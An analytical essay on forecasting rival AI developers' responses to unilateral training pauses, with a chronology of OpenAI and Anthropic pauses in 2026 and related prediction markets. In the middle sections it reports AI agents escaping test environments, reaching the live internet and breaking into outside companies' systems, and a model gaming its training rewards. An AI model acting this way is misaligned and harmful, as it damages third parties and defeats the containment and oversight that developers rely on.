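# Forecasting how rival AI developers respond when one of them pauses

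## What it means to forecast a rival's response to a pause

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several developers in China. Each new model comes from a training run, a computation that can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. Occasionally a company stops or postpones some of this work because it doubts that the next model would be safe or that it could keep the model secure. The pause is unilateral if the company decides on it independently, with no agreement that others will do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused unilaterally in 2026.

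A forecast of rivals' responses estimates how likely each rival is to stop a training run within a set period, such as 60 days, after one leading company stops one of its own. The first company's pause is called the trigger. A rival's pause that begins within that period is called a follow-on pause, whether or not the trigger caused it.

A company deciding whether to pause has good reason to want an estimate of how likely its rivals are to follow. In the simplest case, there is one rival, which either follows or doesn't. If p is the probability that it follows, G is the benefit of pausing if it does, and L is the loss if it doesn't, then pausing is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L/(G + L). If the loss would be three times the benefit, the company needs to be more than 75% confident that its rival will follow. If it can find a way to pause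 that cuts the loss to a third of the benefit, the threshold falls to 25%. Real decisions are more complicated, but most of the public argument about pausing alone is over p and L, usually without numbers.

### Whether a lone pause is worth making

Many people inside the industry think p is low. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accept that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company slowing by itself risks ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic took this view of its own position in June 2026. Dawn quoted it as saying that a pause by one lab would change "who the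 front-runner is" and accomplish little else.

The companies most worried about safety are the most likely to observe a pause, according to *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a debate among forecasters and AI risk campaigners. If that is right, the lead passes to the developers least worried about safety.

People who hold this view often cite the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. An analysis in Lawfare treats this as a collective action problem in which no lab went first because none could be confident that the others would follow. That may well be part of the reason, but there are more mundane explanations. According to *Pause For Thought*, most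 people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway, which would have made the pause close to meaningless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives at least one company's own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much.

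The letter is poor evidence about how rivals respond to a pause, because no developer paused and there was no response to observe. The episode does suggest that a public appeal to all developers at once is not enough to produce a first pause.

In the argument about China, the rival is a country rather than a company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, that puts the chance of a Chinese pause at zero, and Amodei's estimate is a little higher. In a post of 6 December, covered in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Amodei opposed any American pause that wasn't part of a global one including China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", "but we should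 try".

How much China's response matters depends on the length of the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if a six-week pause set a company back a full six weeks, it would use up only an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but it could use up half of a three-month lead over another American company. Domestic rivals are therefore the more pressing worry in a short pause, and competition from China is a stronger argument against a long one.

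The opposing claim is that companies copy each other's good behaviour, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". This happens partly through recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a founder's recollection without a count of cases, and most such practices presumably require a company to give up much less than halting a training run would. Amodei also doesn't offer it as a reason to expect rivals to follow a pause, and the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

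Others argue for pausing first. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China ahead of negotiations. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. On this view, China's odds of joining are low but not fixed, since an early pause might raise them.

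The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving focuses on L instead. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander had criticised campaigners for what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, one that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a sensible unilateral pause is limited. The company stops frontier training on its own terms, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody else pauses. If it guesses wrong about its rivals, it loses weeks or months of progress but need not give up its place in the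 field permanently.

Irving also doubts that a prior agreement is easier to get than a pause, since the agreement would require companies to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about one another. That seems right, but Irving's own plan has the same problem. A company that plans to resume unless others follow has to decide whether they have followed, which may be unclear if, for example, a rival praises the decision to pause and delays one experiment.

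### Five ways a rival can respond

A forecast that allows only "follows" or "doesn't follow" throws away much of what a company would want to know. There are at least five responses to separate:

1. A matching pause. The rival stops or delays comparable work of its own. This is the only response that counts as a follow-on pause.
2. A partial slowdown. The rival keeps training but accepts some new delay or limit, such as a waiting period before it uses a new model to help build the next one.
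3. A statement of support only. The rival's leaders endorse the pause, and the work goes on as planned.
4. No change, in words or in work.
5. Acceleration. The rival brings a training run forward, adds computing power or hires researchers away from the company that paused.

Statements need their own category because a company can make one without stopping a training run. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both endorsed Amodei's September essay on slowing down, as AsiaOne noted. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, described a long history of technology companies saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A proposal for future limits also counts as a statement until a company adopts those limits. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published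 an essay suggesting limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the same day Amodei disclosed a delay to Anthropic's next model.

Whether a measure is a pause or a partial slowdown is a weaker guide than one might expect to how much delay it causes. Lifland estimated the effect of delaying pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, a figure Lifland thought slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period before each new model could assist in AI research sounds more like a procedural rule than a pause, but it delayed the full automation of that research by about two weeks if a company kept to it throughout. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty.

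Acceleration is the hardest of the five responses to establish, because AI companies are always speeding up and a rival that merely carries out its existing plans will look as if it is accelerating. To tell the difference, a forecaster needs some record of those plans from before the trigger, and companies seldom publish one. Nora Belrose, a participant in the 2023 debate, predicted that governments outside a pause would push investment in the hope of leaping ahead, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to labs there. Belrose had a government-imposed pause in mind, but the same incentives could act on a rival company.

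The categories also overlap, since a rival can praise a pause and still buy more chips. The question therefore needs a rule for mixed cases so that the five probabilities add up to 100%. A workable rule is to classify a rival by what it does with its training and development, and to use the third category only when the rival has changed what it says and nothing else.

### Conditional forecasts and how to score them

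A conditional forecast is a probability for one event on the assumption that another event happens. Write T for the trigger and F for a follow-on pause by a particular rival. Then

P(F|T) = P(F and T) / P(T)

where P(F|T) reads "the probability of F given T". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that company A pauses this year, and a 6% chance that A pauses and company B follows within 60 days. The conditional forecast is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Someone who hears only the 6% might conclude that B would almost certainly ignore A, when most of that low figure comes from doubt that A will pause at all. Nor does the 30% tell A how far its own pause would move B, because a common cause, such as a security incident that alarms both companies, could lead each to pause independently.

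Calibration and the Brier score help in judging such forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance actually happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Say a forecaster gives three rivals a 30%, 10% and 60% chance of a follow-on pause, and after the trigger only the third one pauses. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, which average to a score of about 0.087. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A sceptic who gave all three rivals 0% would score 0.333. But if the third rival had carried on, the sceptic would have had a perfect 0 and the first forecaster 0.153. So one rival's decision after a single trigger can reverse the ranking, and the three answers aren't fully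 separate tests, because all the rivals are reacting to the same event.

The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Over many questions, it also rewards telling likely cases from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by giving every rival the same average rate. Both measures need many resolved forecasts to be informative, and unilateral pauses are rare.

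Forecasts of how rivals would respond to a pause can rarely be scored, because they depend on a pause that usually doesn't happen. When it doesn't, the people running the question annul it, which means that they never score it. Recording the outcome as "no rival paused" would reward whoever gave the lowest probability, even though forecasts of 5% and 95% are equally untested. If someone had asked in March 2023 whether other labs would follow the first to heed the open letter calling for a pause, the question would have been annulled because no lab paused.

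### What a question must settle in advance

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For a rival's response to a pause, they must specify who counts as a rival, what counts as a pause, when the forecast period starts and who judges the outcome.

The probability of a pause can change several-fold depending on which rivals the question covers. If five companies each have a 10% chance of following, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one follows is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. It is lower if they tend to move together. The forecast for "Will any rival pause?" can therefore be much higher than the forecast for "Will Google pause?" A question limited to American companies also cannot test Bessent's claim about China.

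Defining a pause is harder. Participants in the 2023 debate could not agree on what the word meant, and one of them, David Manheim, said afterwards that many opponents had been against something other than what supporters were proposing. The difficulty remains three years later. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had "delayed" pretraining, while StanislavKrym wrote in a headline about the news that pretraining "is paused". Irving wants each company to define its own pause, because that disrupts its work least. This is sensible for the company, but it makes pauses hard to compare, since two companies could both pause without stopping the same thing. A forecasting question can avoid this problem by specifying what kind of work must stop and for how long. It should also require that the work was otherwise due to go ahead, or a company with no training run scheduled could claim a pause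 without stopping anything.

The period for measuring rivals' responses could start on the day the work stops, the day the company announces the pause or the day a newspaper finds out. Anthropic's delay began in November, and Amodei disclosed it on the 30th of that month. A 60-day period counted from the decision would have included days when rivals may not have known about the delay. Counting from the announcement avoids this but misses earlier responses by any rival that learned of the pause privately.

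The last issue is who decides how a forecasting question resolves. Outsiders can rarely see whether a training run has stopped, and companies have reasons to describe their own conduct favorably. Fortune reported that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown, and Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Most question writers have no such verification to rely on, but they can at least name the evidence they will accept, such as a dated company statement or an evaluator's report, and say how the question resolves if none has appeared by the deadline.

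## The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training twice. None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work, and the three that have ended lasted only weeks. They are still the closest thing so far to a test of how rivals respond to a pause, because, unlike in 2023, a developer went first. The evidence is hard to interpret because both companies had security incidents that summer and usually stopped the work well before they told the public.

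### The July incidents and the first pauses

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, this disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in setting up an outside testing environment left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case involving Claude. Meta disclosed an incident of its own the same week, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its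 new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

OpenAI stopped work in stages. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed limited use again fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL comes after pretraining and trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it does well. On 18 August, the largest RL run OpenAI had planned was still on hold, with no start date.

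A second reason for caution arose on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next model, might have hacking abilities at the level its safety policy labels "critical". It kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

The public learned about the pauses in stages. By 30 July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported. Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August and *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) three days later. The second article described the slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI gave more details on 18 August, but no start or end date for the two-week RL pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed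 US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the company's first halt to July. A forecaster who treats Altman's remark as the trigger will therefore date it nearly three weeks earlier than one who uses OpenAI's full announcement.

OpenAI still began releasing Astra in the first days of September, less than a month after the finding about its hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

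In a risk report on 14 August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too. It had halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own tests, and paused its higher-risk RL environments "for several weeks". (An RL environment is a set of tasks the model practises on, with a rule for scoring it.) Most RL had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

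In the same post, Anthropic described slowdowns from earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Neither the February rollback nor the April freeze was a training halt like the one OpenAI announced in August. But the freeze did take up research time, and Anthropic's post described it about four months after it began. A rival's follow-on pause could easily go unnoticed by outsiders for as long.

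### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), dates from the same July and has 1,171 signatures by its own count. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. They asked the US government for help and did not ask any company to pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies within hours of its publication.

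One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". At about the same time, Altman said that OpenAI had just paused some of its training. Both can be right, because Gao was writing about leaving the race and Altman was describing a repair that would take a few weeks. A forecaster could still put a high probability on short pauses for repairs while expecting no company to leave the race unilaterally.

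John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed hoping that labs would voluntarily start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. That suggests at least some signatories saw the request to Washington as a first step and did not think labs should wait for the government to act.

### September: endorsements and a second halt at OpenAI

By early September, Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, although agreement might be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. That halt was unrelated to safety, though it could easily be miscounted as a safety pause.

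Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out around this time, and on 12 and 13 September the heads of other leading labs, including Altman and Musk, backed a slower pace. Amodei wrote that he had come to support slowing down because AI was now speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

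The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it would take whatever its rivals did. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The essay specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the September endorsements were for something milder than a pause and committed nobody to stopping a training run.

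A week later OpenAI halted training again. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all tool use by those models, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

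The wider pause became public on 25 or 26 September. According to Condon, the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday the 25th, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Most likely, one run stopped on the 20th and the rest some days later.

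On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. On 23 October, more than three weeks after the pause ended, it published a technical account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI had strengthened its containment, partly by building offline environments, and had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries.

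The US government did not pressure other companies to pause too. President Trump had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was "primarily" to gain time to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. According to Lotz, Amodei stressed that the decision was proactive and that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it.

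Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* within hours. They suggested limits on superintelligence, but also credited competition with driving progress and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Neither Lotz nor Landymore mentions a new pause at OpenAI.

### What the safety policies had said about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a written policy on when they will hold a model back, and both policies cover what happens if competitors are less careful. These policies might seem a good starting point for a forecast.

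During the summer, OpenAI's policy was the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. So once OpenAI thought that Astra might be at that level, its rules called for tighter controls regardless of what Anthropic or Google was doing.

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. In August the company raised its requirements instead. Altman wrote on X that the whole field would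 have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Firstpost quoted Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, as saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

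Anthropic's own statements would have been a poor basis for forecasting its behaviour. The company gave up its commitment to pause in February, said in June that a lone pause would do little except change which company was ahead, and said on 14 August that it did not need to pause. Yet it held back training twice between July and November. Kaplan was probably objecting to promises more than to pauses. A company that has promised nothing can stop when it would lose little by stopping, choose which work to stop, and decide when to tell people. Both of Anthropic's pauses were limited in these ways. The November delay would also fit the company's remaining promise if Anthropic believed it was ahead, but the reasons Amodei gave were about security and alignment.

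OpenAI's policy was a better guide, mostly because it depended on what OpenAI's own models could do. The company's reason for pausing in September also concerned its own model, which had reached the live internet even though OpenAI's safety argument assumed it could not.

No company gave a rival's pause as its reason for any of the four pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. Ad hoc decisions are also much harder to forecast, because each one depends on facts that only the company has.

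### Rivals' responses at 30 and 60 days

The table classifies rivals' reactions to three triggers, each an announcement or a halt, under the five responses, from a matching pause to acceleration. "Unknown" means that public statements don't establish whether the company paused or carried on. "Open" means that the window had not closed by 6 December 2026.

| Trigger and window | Anthropic or OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Leading Chinese labs |
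|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August; 30 days, to 17 September | Anthropic: statement of support. Its own RL pause began before the trigger, after its own incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Statement of support; effect on training unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 18 August; 60 days, to 17 October | Anthropic: no later matching pause disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the September statement | Unknown |
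| OpenAI, 20 September; 30 days, to 20 October | Anthropic: no matching pause disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 20 September; 60 days, to 19 November | Anthropic: unclear. It delayed pretraining in November, for reasons it says involved no incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 30 November; 30 days, to 30 December | OpenAI: statement only so far. Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
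| Anthropic, 30 November; 60 days, to 29 January 2027 | OpenAI: statement only so far. Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers are "unknown" rather than "no change" because these companies may have held work back in August or September without saying so. On 19 August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* was reporting that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. "No change" would have been the natural entry for Anthropic that day, but it would have been wrong two weeks later.

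The first row counts two statements as support, which is a generous reading of both. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay and a slower pace, not specifically OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic is counted because it saw no need to pause in mid-August, but Amodei, who heads the company, called for a slower industry in September. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but in a personal capacity and in July, before the first trigger.

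Anthropic's entry for the 60 days after 20 September depends on when its delay began, a date the company has not published. Its announcement on 30 November came 71 days after the trigger, too late to count, but a follow-on pause counts from the day it begins. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends on 1 January, it began on 20 November. That is one day too late for a window that opens on 20 September, but well within one that opens on 26 September, when the press was reporting the pause. A market or tournament could therefore resolve either way on the same facts, depending on which opening date it used.

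A similar error is possible in the other direction. Suppose someone had taken Anthropic's disclosure of 31 August as a trigger and asked whether OpenAI would begin a pause within 30 days. OpenAI began one 20 days later, so its September halt would count as a follow-on pause under the definition, even though it was caused by a fault in OpenAI's own network restrictions and had nothing to do with Anthropic.

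A rival may also have a respectable reason not to pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that labs don't have to slow down by a set number of weeks, as long as they take the time they need to make their models reasonably safe. On that view, a company that already meets the standard has no reason to stop when another falls short. Anthropic made roughly this argument in August. A forecast of "no change" doesn't distinguish such a company from one that is taking advantage of the other's pause.

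### Did Anthropic follow OpenAI?

Anthropic's account implies that its pause began before OpenAI's full announcement on 18 August, so that announcement can't have caused it. Anthropic announced its pause 13 days later, on 31 August. It says the pause of higher-risk RL lasted several weeks, and most RL had resumed by the 31st. A pause of two weeks or more that was over by then must have begun before 18 August. The headline on Nolan's article, which has Anthropic "following" OpenAI, is correct about the order of the announcements but doesn't establish which company stopped work first.

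By 30 July Altman had mentioned a training pause, so Anthropic could still have been reacting to that. But it had a more pressing reason to pause. Its models had broken into real systems, partly because of mistakes in how it set up and monitored its tests, and it paused the work most likely to cause another such incident. It would probably have paused even if OpenAI had kept training.

OpenAI still influenced Anthropic by disclosing its incident on 21 July. Anthropic went looking for incidents of its own because of that disclosure, and it says that OpenAI's account also showed it that it needed to harden its testing environments. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might not have found its three cases that month, and might not have paused in August. Anthropic apparently responded much more to the news of what had gone wrong at OpenAI than to the news that OpenAI had paused. This distinction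 matters to a company deciding whether to pause, because publishing an incident report is a separate decision.

The employee statement seems unlikely to have started either pause, although some people in the industry credited it. An account on X called Roon, which many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, greeted the two announcements with "Pacing the frontier success story?" But the same incidents prompted both the statement and the pauses, and the signatories had asked for government help because they thought companies couldn't easily slow down alone. The statement may have made the companies readier to announce what they had done. Staff pressure more generally may also have contributed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety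 systems and several other senior people.

The August pauses appear to have had a common cause. Similar faults came to light at both companies within ten days, and each responded by stopping similar work. Meta had an incident in the same few weeks, and Axios reported that every major lab had disclosed incidents. Even if Meta or Google DeepMind turned out to have paused in August, that would be weak evidence that OpenAI's pause had influenced them.

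The September pause is a slightly better test of how rivals respond. The fault was specific to OpenAI's network, so rivals didn't automatically share it, and the pause was broader than the one in August. No company is known to have matched it within 30 days. But OpenAI resumed training after 11 days and had presented the pause as a repair from the start, so rivals had little time to respond and little to follow.

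### Why the November delay is the cleaner trigger

According to Amodei, no incident prompted Anthropic to delay pretraining. If OpenAI or Google now postpones a training run, the cause is less likely to be a shared security scare than it was in August, and more likely to be Anthropic's example.

The November delay is also much easier to write a question about. Amodei said which work had stopped, when it had been due to start, and the earliest month in which it might begin. These details satisfy the requirement that the company really had something to postpone. Anthropic announced the delay and its reasons on a single day, so the question's time window can start on 30 November without much argument. The question should also specify what would count as a matching response. OpenAI's two pauses involved RL and evaluation, whereas Anthropic put off pretraining, and a rival with no pretraining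 run due before the end of January could not match that exactly.

Some causes are still common to all the companies. They face the same politics and the same worries about AI improving itself, and Landymore describes a spate of hacks in the autumn that people blamed on AI. OpenAI's essay on the day of the announcement also suggests common causes. Altman and Brockman could hardly have conceived and written a company position on superintelligence in the few hours after Amodei's post, so both essays presumably grew out of concerns that had been building for months. Anthropic's decision may also owe something to OpenAI's September pause, and the claim that no incident was involved comes from the company, which has an interest in looking prudent.

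A new incident could spoil the test by leading OpenAI to pause before the window closes for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It began two pauses in the 132 days between 21 July and 30 November, counting the first from the disclosure of the Hugging Face incident. If pauses continued at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any 60 days would be about 60%. This estimate is crude because it rests on two events, and it is probably too high because the count starts with an incident and OpenAI has since rebuilt its containment. Still, a forecaster could reasonably give OpenAI a substantial chance of pausing by 29 January while believing that Anthropic's delay will have no effect on OpenAI.

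A pause could also lead rivals to accelerate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to race towards superintelligence, and that this strategy draws rivals into racing as well as into better practices. A rival that sees itself in a race might treat Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining as a chance to catch up.

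A forecasting question about influence would therefore have to count only delays by a rival that had no incident of its own to explain them. Of the four pauses in the second half of 2026, only Anthropic's in November qualifies.

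## Public forecasting questions about AI pauses

Well before OpenAI paused, forecasters were estimating the probability of AI pauses, mainly on four public websites. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities and the site combines them into a community forecast. Manifold runs prediction markets in play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 10 cents for a $1 contract means traders collectively give the event about a 10% chance.

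Nearly all the questions were about whether any company would pause by some date. Their forecasts therefore estimate P(T), the chance of a trigger, but a company considering a pause needs P(F|T), the chance that a rival follows if the trigger occurs. The forecasts still show how well forecasters anticipated the 2026 pauses, and in principle a forecaster can combine two such questions to get a conditional forecast.

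### Questions that closed before 2026

In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (2023), Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because the company had detected dangerous capabilities. The question opened on 30 September 2023 and attracted 52 forecasters. It resolved No for all three companies on 13 January 2025. This means only that no pause was publicly known, since a company could have held back a model without disclosing it.

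The next question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024), was stricter. It required at least one of the three to announce before 2026 that it was pausing every training run "above a certain size" and to give safety as the reason. The question did not specify the size, and a pause of any length would count.

Forecasters thought a pause unlikely from early on and became surer over time. Around October 2024, the community forecast on Metaculus was 5%, with 82 forecasters. It fell to 2.5% by mid-2025 and to 0.1% by October 2025, with 129 forecasters. The approaching deadline explains only part of this fall. On its own, it would have lowered the forecast from 5% to about 1% over that year, so forecasters must also have grown more confident that no company would stop.

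No company made such an announcement in time. A forecast of 5% therefore scores 0.0025, which is excellent but not very informative, because someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 0% would have done slightly better. Less than nine months after the deadline, OpenAI paused all training of its most capable models, which is close to what the question described. The forecasters were right about 2025, but their 0.1% would have been badly wrong in 2026 as a general estimate of how often companies pause.

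Manifold ran *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the Metaculus question designed to resolve the same way. Its 57 traders put the chance at 12%, probably in late 2024, when Metaculus was at about 5%. By early 2025 Manifold's price had dropped to 4%. Two groups with the same public information had differed by about seven percentage points. A difference that size has little effect on the Brier score when the answer is No (12% scores 0.014), but it can greatly change the result of dividing one small probability by another.

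### The Kalshi contract

Kalshi's contract, which opened in December 2024, was far easier to satisfy. Under its full terms (*AIPAUSE*), it pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of "any model", or "any other AI research", for safety reasons. The version that ran through 2026 had a deadline of 1 January 2027.

Traders also thought a pause was unlikely. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) was priced at 10% on 3 June 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* was at 13% that month. About seven weeks after 3 June, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and began to stop work.

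These prices reflect very little trading. In the 24 hours before ClearMarket's snapshot, traders exchanged $4. ClearMarket put the total since the contract opened at about $5,000, while the copy of Kalshi's own page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* showed $27,258. The larger figure may be the number of contracts traded, each worth $1 if it pays out, and the smaller one the amount traders paid for them. On either figure, a few people with modest sums could have set the price.

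The rules also bar employees of the four companies from trading, along with anyone who holds important non-public information. This sensibly protects other traders, but it also excludes the people who would know about a pause weeks before the public. If the clause on "any other AI research" covers Anthropic's April freeze on changes to its RL environments, and if the freeze was for safety reasons, then traders in June were giving a 10% chance to something that had already happened.

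It is unclear whether Kalshi has settled the contract. Under its terms, the contract closes early if a qualifying event occurs, and the two-week RL pause that OpenAI described on 18 August appears to qualify. The full terms allow the companies' own releases as evidence, but the short rules that traders see list only The New York Times. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, traders had complained that the question was subjective and depended on media coverage.

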